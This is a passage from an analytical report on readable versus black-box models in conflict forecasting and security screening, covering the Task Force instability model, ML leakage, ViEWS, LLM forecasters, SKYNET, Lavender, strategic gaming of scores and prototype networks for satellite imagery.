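| Type of regime | Partial democracy with factionalism, against full autocracy | 37 |
| | Partial autocracy, against full autocracy | 6.4 |
| | Partial democracy without factionalism, against full autocracy | 6.2 |
| | Full democracy, against full autocracy | 2.7 |
| Infant mortality | High (75th percentile), against low (25th) | 6.6 |
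| Neighbours | Four or more with armed conflict, against fewer | 22 |
| State-led discrimination | Present, against absent | 1.9 |

A partial democracy "with factionalism" holds competitive elections, but its political blocs pursue narrow interests and treat politics as winner-takes-all. Thailand before its 2006 coup is one example. The figure of 37 is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 13.5 to 101. The gap between full democracy and full autocracy may be due to chance.

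An analyst could use this table by hand, much like a scoring rule. Goldstone and colleagues had expected to need many variables, interactions between them, and separate models for different kinds of instability. They also trained neural networks, which did not forecast substantially better.

Because outbreaks are so rare, they borrowed the case-control method from medicine, where researchers compare patients who have a disease with similar people who don't. For example, if a country in sub-Saharan Africa became unstable in 1969, they randomly picked three others in the region that had stayed stable from 1965 to 1971, and compared all four as they were in 1967. In total, they had 117 outbreaks and 351 controls.

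The political scientist James Vreeland has objected to the table's largest number. The experts who code factionalism count low-level violence, such as intimidation at elections, as part of it, so the model might be predicting violence from violence. This objection would be hard to raise against a black box. When Goldstone and colleagues added direct measures of unrest to the model, the effect of regime type barely changed. Another problem is that the researchers define many regime changes as a fall of six or more points on a 21-point scale from autocracy to democracy, and a full autocracy has little room to fall. That could inflate the contrast with other regimes, but for civil wars alone factionalism still multiplies the odds by about 28.

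### What "over 80 percent" measures

Goldstone and colleagues report an accuracy of over 80 percent. At a cut-off chosen to make the error rates for onsets and controls about equal, their model correctly classified 80.3 percent of the onsets and 81.8 percent of the controls. But one in four countries in this sample was about to become unstable, compared with about one in fifty in the real world. In the same sample, instability followed 87 percent of the cases in the top tenth of risk scores, a figure that is easy to misread as a forecast.

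The researchers also ran a more realistic test. For each year from 1995 to 2004, they refitted the model on earlier data only, ranked all eligible countries, and treated the top fifth as a warning:

| Country-years | Became unstable | Stayed stable |
|---|---|---|
| Top fifth of risk | 18 | 233 |
| Everyone else | 3 | 992 |

The model predicted 86 percent of the onsets and correctly classified 81 percent of the stable cases, but only 7 percent of its warnings were right. It would have given an analyst a list of about 25 countries each year, of which about two would have become unstable. Even among the tenth of cases it ranked most at risk, only about 11 percent became unstable.

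Some of the other warnings may have been early rather than wrong. Goldstone and colleagues estimate that almost half of the countries entering the top tenth become unstable within five years, though this comes from the matched sample. A country on the list was about four times as likely as average to become unstable. This helps analysts decide which countries to spend time on, but it is much too weak a basis for telling a minister that a government is about to fall.

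The test also wasn't fully independent, because the researchers had picked their four variables using data up to 2003, which overlapped with the test period. Only four of the 21 onsets were new to them, and the model put three of those in the top fifth.

### Random forests and leakage

In 2016 David Muchlinski and colleagues reported that random forests predicted civil wars far better than logistic regression, the kind of formula the Task Force had used. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, as the customs unit's model did with 500. Other papers made similar claims for complex models, and some reported nearly perfect prediction.

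Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, checked these claims by rerunning the analyses. Of 124 papers, 12 predicted civil war, tested their predictions on separate data, and shared all their code and data. Kapoor and Narayanan found errors in four of the 12, the same four that had claimed an advantage for complex models. All four had appeared in leading journals. Once the errors were corrected, no complex model did substantively better than logistic regression. In one paper, by Yu Wang, the gap in AUC shrank from 0.14 to 0.01.

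The errors were all forms of leakage, in which a model gets information in testing that it wouldn't have in real use. Muchlinski's data had gaps, as data on poor countries usually do, and his team filled them in the training and test data together.

In an invented, extreme example, half the rows in a table lack a figure for agricultural exports, and a program fills each gap with the average for rows that had the same outcome. Peaceful years get 12 percent and years in which a war began get 31 percent, so each filled value reveals the outcome. A random forest can learn to predict war whenever it finds the value 31, and it will look very accurate on test data filled the same way. It loses this advantage when forecasting next year, because nobody can fill the gaps this way without knowing the outcome.

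Leakage can also make a simple model look more accurate than it is. But a random forest can single out one suspicious export value, while a logistic regression can only give exports a higher or lower weight. Kapoor and Narayanan likewise found that complex models picked up these false patterns more easily.

A readable model could have prevented only some of these errors. One of the four papers used variables that stood in for the outcome, and an expert might have spotted one of them in a points table. But a list of variables doesn't show whether missing values were filled in badly. Princeton University's project web page, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, notes that nobody could have caught any of the four errors by reading the papers. An agency that buys a sealed model because of its test results is in the same position as those papers' readers, so it should insist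 on rerunning the test with data the vendor has never held.

### A model that aged

In *The Future is a Moving Target*, published in the *British Journal of Political Science*, Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) found that the Task Force model's predictive power had varied substantially over time. It peaked in 1995–2004, the period Goldstone and colleagues had used for their test, and was relatively poor in later years. The Arab uprisings explain only part of the decline; they broke out in autocracies, which the model rates as the safest regimes. Bowlsby and colleagues found similar problems in models of non-violent uprisings and of armed conflict, and concluded that the causes of instability change over time.

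The model's readability did not prevent this failure. Anyone who looked at the table in 2010 could see that the model treated autocracies as stable, but could not see that this assumption would soon stop holding. Readability is more useful after a failure, because an analyst can tell which assumption was wrong and whether the forecast for the country she covers depended on it.

The model also lost an input. *Explainable models for forecasting the emergence of political instability* (Baillie, Howe and colleagues, 2021) reports that nobody had updated the discrimination variable since 2009. A short model that relies on a hand-coded variable stops working when people no longer update that variable.

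### A model built to be explained

Baillie and colleagues tried to build the smallest model that still predicted well, using only public data with regular updates. They wanted policymakers to be able to follow each forecast and expected them to ignore any they couldn't. They added variables from a long list to a logistic regression, one at a time, and stopped when another variable brought no statistically significant gain. The final model used regime type, infant mortality, and years since the last instability.

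They measured success by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). As a forecaster lowers the threshold for a warning, she catches more onsets, but a smaller share of her warnings are right. AUPRC is roughly the share of warnings that are right, averaged over all thresholds. A perfect model scores 1 and guessing scores the base rate, so AUPRC is a much stricter measure than AUC for rare events.

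The one-year model scored 0.108 on years before 2000 and 0.078 on the held-out years, 2000–2015. The base rate was about 0.02, so the model did several times better than guessing but was still wrong most of the time. The two-year model scored 0.084 on the later years, but doubling the horizon roughly doubles the base rate, so that score is less impressive than it looks. Baillie and colleagues take the later results as evidence that the models are not overfitted, since they fall within the confidence intervals from the earlier period. But those intervals were wide, running from 0.04 to 0.18 for the one-year model.

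They also tried lasso regression, which chooses variables automatically. It kept 11 variables on average, but a different set on each run. It scored 0.038 at one year and tied at two years. In this case, the larger model was harder to explain and no more accurate.

For any forecast, a reader can change one input and look up the result. These are the two-year model's risks for two countries that did become unstable, under every type of regime:

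| Type of regime | Central African Republic, 2002 | Côte d'Ivoire, 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Factional democracy | 30% (actual) | 31% |
| Autocracy | 12% | 10% (actual) |
| Partial autocracy | 9% | 10% |
| Partial democracy | 3% | 5% |
| Democracy | 3% | 2% |

A briefer could explain in a sentence that the Central African Republic's risk came mainly from its regime, or that Côte d'Ivoire's came mainly from infant mortality, which by itself gave a risk of 9 percent.

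The same table also shows how easily people can read too much into a clear model. Baillie and colleagues warn that the figures for democracy, the most striking in the table, are extrapolations because their data contain no comparable cases. They also decline to call infant mortality a cause of instability. Yet they conclude from the Côte d'Ivoire column that it "would be advantageous to encourage a partial degree of democracy" there. The model shows that partial democracies have had fewer outbreaks than similar autocracies, but not what happens when someone pushes an autocracy towards democracy. On the way, the country might become the type of regime with the highest risk in the table.

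### ViEWS and its rivals

Most forecasting has since moved from predicting by country and year to predicting by small area and month. ViEWS, a public early-warning system run by researchers in Sweden and Norway, divides the map into squares about 50 kilometres wide and predicts violence in each. It combines many machine-learning models and hundreds of variables, so nobody can follow how it gets from its inputs to a prediction.

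Simon Polichinel von der Maase (2025), in *The Currents of Conflict*, tried to match the 2019 version of ViEWS using only the record of past deaths. He fitted smooth curves to each square's history with Gaussian processes, a method that estimates from the data how quickly old information loses its value. For the short-term trend, the correlation between two months d months apart is

(1 + √3·d/ℓ) × exp(−√3·d/ℓ)

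where the data gave ℓ = 4.09. Two months that are four months apart have a correlation of about 0.5, and after a year it is down to 0.04. The long-term trend uses a different formula with ℓ = 122, and keeps a correlation of 0.96 even after three years. He built similar trends from the violence in surrounding squares and kept the four most useful features. The results below are for Africa in 2015–2017, and average precision is an estimate of AUPRC:

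| Model | AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| ViEWS baseline | 0.632 | 0.049 |
| ViEWS baseline plus conflict history | 0.892 | 0.225 |
| ViEWS, full ensemble | 0.948 | 0.277 |
| Four features from past conflict | 0.932 | 0.270 |

A model using four features came within 0.017 of the full system's AUC, and did better than it for the first three months of the forecast. An analyst could look at the four curves for a square and see whether violence there was rising, but she couldn't work out the probability from them, because von der Maase fed the features into 1,000 random forests.

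With a model published in April 2026, an analyst can trace a forecast to the past cases behind it. *The geometry of conflict* (Schincariol, 2026) treats a year of deaths in a conflict zone as a three-dimensional shape, with two axes for location and one for time. Its program, ShapeFinder, searches the record since 1989 for similar shapes of roughly the same extent, whatever the number of deaths. It then groups the sequences that followed them and forecasts the average of the largest group. For the Kenya–Somalia border in early 2023, that group contained ten past cases. ViEWS predicted that 19 squares would each have more than seven deaths, and ShapeFinder predicted 8 such squares. The actual number of squares was 7.

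Across four half-year periods in 2022 and 2023, ShapeFinder had a lower squared error than ViEWS in over 62 percent of squares. Many of the gains were tiny, and the comparison was not quite fair because ViEWS is designed to forecast 36 months ahead rather than six. Schincariol also admits that people struggle to judge whether two three-dimensional shapes are alike. Even so, a regional expert can look at ShapeFinder's list of dates and places and object that a border war in Mali is a poor guide to one in Somalia.

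DynAttn, which Iacus, Qi and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)*, shows how broadly the word "interpretable" can be applied. It is a neural network with about 880,000 parameters, and its developers train a separate copy for each country or square. In a test covering August 2024 to July 2025, it was substantially more accurate than ViEWS and several other methods, especially on small squares.

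DynAttn multiplies each input by a number called a gate. If the gate is zero, the network ignores that input, which is an exact and useful explanation of the input's role. To explain the effects of other inputs, Iacus and colleagues remove an input or raise it by, say, 10 percent, then rerun the model to see how the forecast changes. These post-hoc explanations are fairly good because they come from the model itself. But DynAttn is still a black box, and an agency that wants its accuracy has to accept it on the basis of its test record.

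### Language models as forecasters

A language model can draw on news reports that haven't been converted into tabular data, but early results were poor. In *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?*, Nemkova, Lingareddy and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 predict the next month's deaths in several countries and converted its numbers into categories such as "escalate" or "stable conflict". For Somalia, these categories were right 83 percent of the time, but the reported precision and recall are exactly what a forecaster would get by giving the same answer every month. When asked for the category directly, GPT-4 was right 17 percent of the time.

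Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 on 660 cases from 22 countries. Llama predicted escalation in every case from the countries that English-language media covered least. GPT-4o predicted no escalations in the most heavily covered countries, where five occurred. Nemkova concludes that the models were sorting countries into types rather than forecasting. A logistic regression with eleven features, none of which identified the country, outperformed both models with an F1 of 0.402.

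That isn't a high bar, since answering "yes" every time gives an F1 of about 0.33 when a fifth of cases escalate. Much stronger language models have appeared since GPT-4o, so these results are weak evidence of what current ones could do. Any new system should at least have to beat the eleven-feature regression on the same cases.

Newer designs give the language model more information. In *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (2026), the system receives recent conflict statistics and scores from two tree-based models, then predicts whether deaths will rise by more than 30 percent in the next two weeks. If it then writes out its reasons, an analyst can question both the written reasons and the scores behind them.

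### Continuing wars and new ones

The main test cases in *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* come from Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine, which all already had serious armed conflicts. The Task Force model leaves out countries with ongoing conflict. An AUC of 0.93 for squares in Africa and an accuracy of 80 percent for stable countries therefore measure different skills and are not comparable.

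Predicting that a war will continue is fairly easy. In the ViEWS comparison, adding conflict history to the baseline raised the AUC from 0.63 to 0.89, and everything else in the system added only 0.06. This also explains why Iacus and colleagues found that slow-moving factors contribute little to forecasts a few months ahead, even though infant mortality and regime type are the core of the Task Force's model and of Baillie's. Such factors help identify which peaceful countries are fragile, but they are no help in predicting whether the fighting in Sudan will get worse next month.

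Models that rely on past violence are of little use where there hasn't been any. ShapeFinder forecasts zero deaths outside zones with recent fighting, and so misses the roughly 10 percent of deaths that occur there. Schincariol points out that zero is the best forecast for such places if the aim is to minimise average error, because false alarms add more error than the rare correct warning removes. An agency that picks its system by average error may therefore choose one that never warns of a new war. Newspaper text may help. Nemkova and colleagues cite work by Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh, who found that the topics in news coverage could predict violence even in countries without a history of it.

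New outbreaks are also too few to settle which model is best. One paper that Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed had only 11 onsets in its test data. Its model had an AUC of 0.85, with a confidence interval from 0.66 to 0.95, and was not significantly better than its rivals. The Task Force's result of 18 out of 21 is also based on few onsets. If the onsets were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 64 to 97 percent, so catching 20 of the 21 would not be enough to show that a black box was better.

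Forecasts of continuing violence can be checked every month against new results from thousands of squares, so an opaque model can build a convincing record within a year or two. A comparable record for new outbreaks would take decades, and by then the causes may have changed. An agency choosing a model to forecast new outbreaks therefore has to rely much more on its experts' judgment of the model's reasoning, which they can assess only if they can read it.

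## What happens when transparent scores are used on people who try to evade them?

A score for individual people has to work against some who are trying to defeat it. Smugglers, for example, change their routes to escape a search, whereas governments don't change their type of regime to escape a bad forecast. The targets are also usually far rarer than coups, which causes trouble even when nobody tries to evade the score.

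### The arithmetic of rare targets

Suppose 100 people in a population of one million are planning attacks. A model flags 90 percent of the attackers and 1 percent of everyone else:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 90 | 10 |
| Everyone else | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Fewer than 1 percent of the 10,089 flags are right. In general, the share of flags that are right is

πd / [πd + (1 − π)f]

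where π is the base rate, d is the share of attackers the model flags, and f is the false-alarm rate. Nothing in the formula depends on how the model works, so a rule list and a black box with the same error rates produce the same 9,999 false flags. Better detection hardly helps. A model that flagged all 100 attackers would still be wrong 99 percent of the time. For half of its flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 11,000.

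The agency could run a second test on everyone the model flags. If that test has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the model's, 81 attackers and about 100 other people remain. But two models that use phone records will tend to make the same mistakes, so the second test needs to use a different kind of evidence, such as an interview.

Readability matters because someone has to review the flags. At an hour each, 10,089 reviews would take one analyst about six years. An analyst who sees that a flag rests on three trips to one city, and not just a score of 0.87, knows what to check and may quickly find an innocent reason for the trips.

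### Models that predict violence

Most published tests of models that make predictions about individuals are too weak to establish error rates this low. *Machine learning for violence prediction* (Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 38 studies of black boxes that predict violent behaviour. The AUCs ranged from 0.68 to 0.99, but the review rated 31 of the studies as having a high risk of bias. Only eight of the 38 reported on calibration, and only three tested a model on outside data. In one of those three, which Rudin co-wrote, a model that predicted violent reoffending within six months had an AUC of 0.85 at first and 0.69 when tested in a different place.

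Half of the 40 models in the review had fewer than ten violent cases per variable. The guidelines the reviewers applied recommend more than 20, to keep a model from fitting chance patterns.

Two of the studies concerned extremism, the subject closest to intelligence work. Of their 2,328 participants combined, 1,420 (61 percent) were positive cases. In a sample like that, more than 99 percent of the flags from the invented model above would be correct, even though its error rates would be the same as in the population of one million.

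Kozhevnikova and her co-authors don't recommend any current model for use. They advise reserving black boxes for large, complex data and using simpler methods, such as logistic regression, for routine records. The review excluded readable models, so this advice is based mainly on other research. One study in the review supports it, since its random forest predicted sexual reoffending no better than logistic regression.

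### Airline passengers

In the late 1990s, US airlines began scoring passengers with a system called CAPS, later CAPPS. *Carnival Booth* (Chakrabarti and Strauss, 2002), a paper for a course at MIT, reconstructs how it worked from news reports, official documents and interviews. A program compared each passenger's history of ticket purchases with a secret profile and flagged the highest-scoring passengers on each flight, plus a few at random. The Justice Department was supposed to check periodically that the profile did not select people by race, religion or sex. Chakrabarti and Strauss guessed that the profile was a neural network.

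*How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?* (Martonosi and Barnett, 2006) reports that CAPPS flagged six of the 19 hijackers on 11 September 2001, and that staff selected three more because of problems with their travel documents. All nine were still able to board. At that time, a CAPPS flag affected only a passenger's checked bags, which staff scanned for explosives. Even in the closer searches at checkpoints, staff did not look for box cutters.

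A readable score would probably have changed little that day, because the search that followed a flag was aimed at the wrong things. It might have helped earlier, if aviation officials could have seen what the profile missed and argued about it.

### SKYNET

The US National Security Agency (NSA) developed SKYNET to find al-Qaeda's couriers in Pakistan from phone records. The NSA's *SKYNET* slides, leaked by Edward Snowden, describe an experiment with seven known courier phones. Analysts trained a random forest on six of them and tested whether it could pick out the seventh from 100,000 random Pakistani phones. They repeated this for each courier and assumed that none of the random phones belonged to a target.

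The slides give false-alarm rates at a cut-off where the method misses half of the couriers. Multiplying those rates by the roughly 55 million phones in the NSA's data gives the last column:

| Method | False-alarm rate | Phones wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the average courier | 20% | 11,000,000 |
| Random forest | 0.18% | 99,000 |
| Random forest, also trained on numbers from reports about couriers | 0.008% | 4,400 |

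If Pakistan had 100 couriers, the best version would have found 50 of them and flagged 4,400 other phones, so about 1 percent of the phones it flagged would have belonged to couriers. Even this estimate is shaky, because the false-alarm rate of 0.008 percent represents only eight of the 100,000 phones in the test, and the cut-off depended on how seven couriers scored.

The forest's false-alarm rate was about 100 times lower than that of the first method in the table, which is fairly easy to follow. This is weaker evidence for the black box than it appears, because an average of seven couriers is a crude model and the NSA did not include a points table or rule list in its comparison.

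The analysts also looked at the 500 highest-scoring phones in the full data. The NSA was already monitoring 21 of them, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. The slides call this "hopefully indicative" of good performance. The overlap shows that the forest's scores were consistent with the agency's earlier suspicions, which may themselves have been wrong.

According to The Intercept (2015), the phone that SKYNET scored highest on the route between Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who had interviewed Osama bin Laden. Zaidan "absolutely" denied belonging to al-Qaeda. A slide labels him a member and shows a watch-list number for him, which suggests that the US government had listed him before SKYNET scored him.

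The slides do not show what the NSA did with the scores, and the agency declined to tell The Intercept. In 2016 Ars Technica published a much stronger allegation, which the Benton Institute's summary of the article repeats in its title, *The NSA’s SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people*. The former NSA director Michael Hayden said in 2014 that the United States kills people based on metadata, but no public document connects SKYNET's scores to a particular strike. In SC Magazine, the statistician Patrick Ball called random forests a good algorithm but the NSA's training data and testing inadequate. A security researcher told the magazine that the scores were more likely to be advice for human analysts.

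Another NSA presentation lists some of the behaviour SKYNET looked for, including trips from Peshawar to Lahore, frequent changes of SIM card, and phones that only receive calls. If these had been rows in a points table, an analyst who knew Pakistan could have warned before anyone ran the model that reporters would score like couriers, because both travel to meet the same people. But an analyst who already believed the watch list would have taken Zaidan's high score as a sign that the model worked, even if she could read how it was calculated.

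### Lavender

Sources on Lavender, an Israeli military system used in Gaza, contradict one another. Human Rights Watch (2024) found a February 2023 presentation in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a machine-learning tool for "finding new terrorists". The officer said the unit first used it in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes the tool is either Lavender or a system built on the same technology.

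The tool used positive-unlabelled learning. An algorithm takes data on some people whom the military suspects of belonging to an armed group, then searches a large unlabelled population for people who resemble them. Some of the unlabelled people may be militants, so nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate from such data without investigating a sample.

The fuller account comes from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, whom Abraham (2024), in *Lavender*, interviewed for +972 Magazine. They alleged that:

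- Lavender gave nearly everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of being a militant, and at its peak marked about 37,000 people.
- The army approved wide use of its lists after checking several hundred names and finding 90 percent of them correct.
- Officers did not have to look at the reasons for a score. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was male.
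- When targets ran short, officers lowered the cut-off.

The IDF, Israel's military, denies using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is a terrorist. It describes the system in question as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and says that analysts must verify each target independently. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders can't fully judge the claims unless the military gives them access.

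If the officers' figures are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people Lavender flagged were not militants. In a population of 2.3 million, that is a false-alarm rate of about 0.16 percent, close to the 0.18 percent for SKYNET's first random forest. At that rate, nearly all of SKYNET's flags would have been wrong, compared with a tenth of Lavender's, because militants in Gaza were far more common than couriers in Pakistan. A wrong flag could also do far more harm in Gaza, where officers allegedly approved bombings based on Lavender's flags.

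The 90 percent figure would also no longer apply once officers lowered the cut-off, because the people they added had lower scores than those in the sample. One of Abraham's sources said a wider definition of a militant brought in police officers and civil defence workers.

A points table might have exposed some of these problems. A book by Unit 8200's commander lists signs that could raise suspicion in a similar system, such as repeatedly changing phones or addresses. Anyone who saw that row in a table during the war could have objected that displaced families do both. Another source alleged that the training data counted some civil defence workers as Hamas operatives. The table wouldn't have shown this, and someone would have had to inspect the labels to find it. A readable model of any kind also doesn't help if officers have 20 seconds and aren't required to read it.

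### When people change their features

A score can also lose accuracy because people respond to it. The field that studies this problem takes its name from Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*. They describe a game between a Jury, which publishes a rule for classifying people, and a Contestant, who can change his features at a cost before the Jury classifies him. The Jury wants to classify the original person correctly, and the Contestant wants a good result at a low price. In the usual notation, a person with features x moves to the features x′ that maximise

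γ·f(x′) − c(x, x′)

where f is 1 for a favourable decision and 0 otherwise, γ is what that decision is worth to him, and c is the cost of the change. He changes his features only if the gain exceeds the cost.

For example, a customs unit gives importers a trust score and lets firms with 60 points or more skip routine inspection. Skipping inspection is worth $1,000 a year to a firm, and the cheapest way to gain a point costs $100. A firm will therefore buy up to ten points, so every firm that started with 50 or more can skip inspection. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) proves that, for scores and costs of this simple kind, the unit's best response is to raise the threshold by the number of points that firms can profitably gain. If the threshold is 70, only firms that started with at least 60 points can profitably reach it.

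The unit again selects the same firms it did originally, but honest firms now have to pay for this. A firm that deserved its 62 points has to spend $800 to gain eight more.

The feature that is cheapest to change determines how far people can move their scores. If the unit drops that feature and the next cheapest way to gain a point costs $500, a firm will buy only two points, and the threshold needs to rise only to 62. The unit also loses what the feature revealed about honest firms, so it has to weigh that loss against the reduction in gaming.

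This remedy assumes that a favourable decision is worth the same to everyone, which is rarely true in security work. If skipping inspection is worth $50,000 to a smuggler, he can afford 500 points at $100 each. No threshold can then keep him out without also excluding the honest firms. The unit needs features that a smuggler cannot change without giving up much of his business:

| Feature | What it takes to change it |
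|---|---|
| Description of the goods | Different words on a form |
| Declared price | A different number, and perhaps more duty |
| Age of the company | Years of waiting, or the purchase of an older firm |
| Ten years of shipments that passed inspection | Ten years of mostly honest trade |

Some changes people make in response to a score are real improvements. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) distinguishes features that cause the outcome, where a change makes the person better qualified, from features that are only correlated with it. The paper assumes that improvement usually takes more effort than gaming. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) finds that people in its model improve when improvement is easy enough and manipulate when it is hard. A customs unit can apply this by making honest compliance easier, for example by offering a simple way to prove a shipment's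 price.

Real people are less calculating than the formula assumes. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) criticises the assumption that they know the rule perfectly, and cites an experiment in which some people changed their features in the wrong direction. User studies in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (2024) found that people do not always respond optimally even to a known rule. Agencies shouldn't rely on such mistakes, because an organised group can learn from experience. People may also ask a language model where to put their effort, a case that *How Strategic Agents Respond* considers.

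### Carnival Booth

Chakrabarti and Strauss argued that people can defeat a secret screening rule without learning what it is. Passengers know whether they have been searched, so a group can find out which of its members the system overlooks and choose one of them for an attack.

They compared CAPS with purely random selection, assuming that a close search catches an armed attacker 75 percent of the time and ordinary screening 25 percent. Both systems search 8 percent of passengers closely. Random selection catches

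0.08 × 0.75 + 0.92 × 0.25 = 29 percent

of attackers, whatever they know. CAPS uses most of its searches on people who fit the profile and selects only 2 percent at random. If the group sends someone whom the profile never flags, CAPS catches

0.02 × 0.75 + 0.98 × 0.25 = 26 percent.

Their simulations suggested that making the profile more accurate would hardly change this, because the group needs only one member who doesn't fit it.

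Under the same assumptions, if the profile flags half of the attackers who have learned nothing about it, CAPS catches about 51 percent of them. That is 22 percentage points more than random selection would catch, while against informed attackers CAPS does 3 points worse. On these numbers, profiling does better overall unless more than about 88 percent of attackers are informed. The paper is right that profiling can do worse than random search, but its numbers don't support abandoning profiles altogether.

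Martonosi and Barnett disputed other assumptions. The argument holds only if the group is large, its members are rated independently, and their ratings stay the same between a trial and an attack. It also leaves out deterrence. In their example, a lone terrorist has a 60 percent chance of being rated high-risk. He would succeed 15 percent of the time if rated high-risk and 80 percent if rated low-risk, and he will not attack if his chance of success is below 25 percent. If he doesn't know his rating, his overall chance is 41 percent, so he attacks. If he finds out first, he attacks only if rated low-risk, and the chance of a successful attack falls to 0.40 × 0.80 = 32 percent.

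This result assumes that he acts alone. If two people are rated independently, the chance that at least one is rated low-risk is 64 percent, and the chance of a successful attack rises to 51 percent. Learning about the system deters individuals but helps groups, unless the ratings of group members are linked. An agency that knows who associates with whom can link these ratings, so that a flag on one member raises the scores of the rest.

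Both papers reach the same practical advice, which is to improve the screening that everyone goes through. In Martonosi and Barnett's model, without random checks, the chance of stopping an attacker is

p₁ + C(p₂ − p₁)

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates of ordinary and close screening, and C is the chance that the profile flags him. They guess that p₁ is 0.2, p₂ is 0.5 and C is 0.5, which gives 0.35. Raising C by 0.05 adds only 0.015. Improving both kinds of screening by 0.05, for instance with better detectors that everyone passes through, adds the full 0.05, and it works on people who have learned how to avoid a flag.

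### Keeping the rule secret

A model can be readable to analysts, auditors and a court without being public, which addresses the common objection that criminals will read it too. The customs unit can keep its three rules as secret as the 500 trees.

The three rules are easier to leak than a model with 200 columns, because a clerk can remember them. They are probably also easier to work out from a small number of decisions. Complexity may therefore give an agency some time, but it doesn't make a model safe, because the argument of *Carnival Booth* applies to any system whose decisions people can observe. The paper's own example was secret and probably a neural network. Researchers at UC San Diego also tested a surplus airport scanner bought on eBay and found that secret evaluation had not made it resistant to attackers who adapt.

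People also change their behaviour without knowing that a particular score exists. Bin Laden had never seen SKYNET's features, but he had guessed the general idea. In a letter of May 2010 quoted by The Intercept, he warned that someone might be monitoring journalists, "especially Ahmad Zaydan", from the ground or by satellite.

Complexity also makes the defender's job harder. With a points table, an analyst can divide the points for each row by the effort needed to fake it and see at once where the score is weakest. With a black box, she has to search for easy changes that lower the score, and she can't be sure she has found them all, while a smuggler needs to find only one.

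### Random checks

Random checks protect against someone who knows the rule completely, because he can't lower his chance of selection by changing his features. They work only if nobody can see the result in advance. *Airline Passenger Screening Can Be Random* responds to a news report that the bar code on US boarding passes revealed who would get a full check. The paper suggests rolling dice at the checkpoint instead, combined with risk-based criteria.

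Random checks also give a customs unit records on unflagged crates, which it would otherwise never open. If 1 percent of all crates hold contraband and the unit opens 200 out of 10,000 at random, it will find contraband in about two. It will need many months to collect enough of these finds to measure the model's performance, but only they show how smugglers with low scores behave.

### Features that only clear people

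An agency can also let a feature cancel a flag but never cause one. Nobody then comes under suspicion for lacking the feature, and the rule can cut false alarms a great deal. Suppose 80 percent of the 9,999 flagged innocent people have a long, verified work history, but only 10 percent of the 90 flagged attackers do. Clearing everyone with such a history leaves about 2,000 innocent people and 81 attackers, so the share of correct flags rises from 0.9 to 3.9 percent.

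If all the attackers acquire the feature, the same rule clears all of them. Brand's lay explanation of *Carnival Booth* makes this point about any system that stops checking people who seem safe, since it fails if even a few of them are dangerous. The checkpoint tree has the same weakness, as its designers conceded, because a second person is enough to clear a car. A feature that clears people should therefore be very hard to fake, and the people it clears should still be checked at random.

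### Regular revision

Changing the rule makes what attackers have learned about it less useful. Chakrabarti and Strauss presumed that the CAPS profile rarely changed, because the Justice Department reviewed it only occasionally. A points table is easier to revise often, since a reviewer can see that one row has changed and ask why. A retrained random forest may differ in thousands of places, so the reviewer has to test the whole model again.

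Every revision also discards some of the evidence that the model works, and where attacks are rare, an agency may wait years for enough cases to test a new version. Rows that are easy to fake lose their value soonest, so it makes sense to revise them most often and to leave rows that are hard to fake unchanged unless there is evidence against them.

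## Can a network that reads satellite images show its reasons?

The points table for crates works because a customs officer knows what each row means. A single pixel in a satellite image has no fixed meaning. It could be bright because of a white deck, a wave or a cloud, and if the camera points slightly further east the next day, the pixel that showed a ship now shows sea.

Flood mapping is a partial exception. Many satellites record infrared light as well as visible colours, and water reflects very little infrared, so a short formula applied to each pixel can map a flood. *An Interpretable Deep Semantic Segmentation Method for Earth Observation* (2022) builds on this with a method that translates what a network has learned back into average band values and if-then rules. The paper reports better results than both the usual water formulas and U-Net, a standard network for such maps. The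 exception is only partial because band values can't identify an object such as a landing ship.

Imagery analysts recognise a ship by its parts, and two kinds of network include a similar step. A prototype network compares parts of a new image with stored parts of training images. A concept bottleneck first predicts named features, such as "gun on the bow", and then uses them to classify the image. Both start with an ordinary image network whose workings nobody can follow, so only the later steps are interpretable.

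### How a prototype network decides

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced the best-known prototype network, ProtoPNet. Rudin was one of them, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, paid for part of the work. They tested it on photographs of birds and cars. Suppose an agency uses it to distinguish landing ships, which carry troops to a beach, from car ferries, which can look similar from above:

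1. An image network turns the picture into a 7-by-7 grid of vectors. Each vector is a list of 128 to 512 numbers that describes one patch.
2. For each type of ship, the network has ten stored prototypes. Each is the vector of a patch from a real training image, such as the helicopter deck of a particular landing ship.
3. The network finds the patch closest to each prototype. If d² is the squared distance between the two vectors, the similarity is log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.
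4. A final layer multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds the results into a score for each type of ship.

Here is an invented case with only two prototypes per type, ε = 0.0001 and every weight equal to 1:

| Stored patch | d² to the closest patch in the new image | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Landing ship: helicopter deck | 0.05 | 3.04 |
| Landing ship: gun on the bow | 0.10 | 2.40 |
| Car ferry: row of lifeboats | 0.50 | 1.10 |
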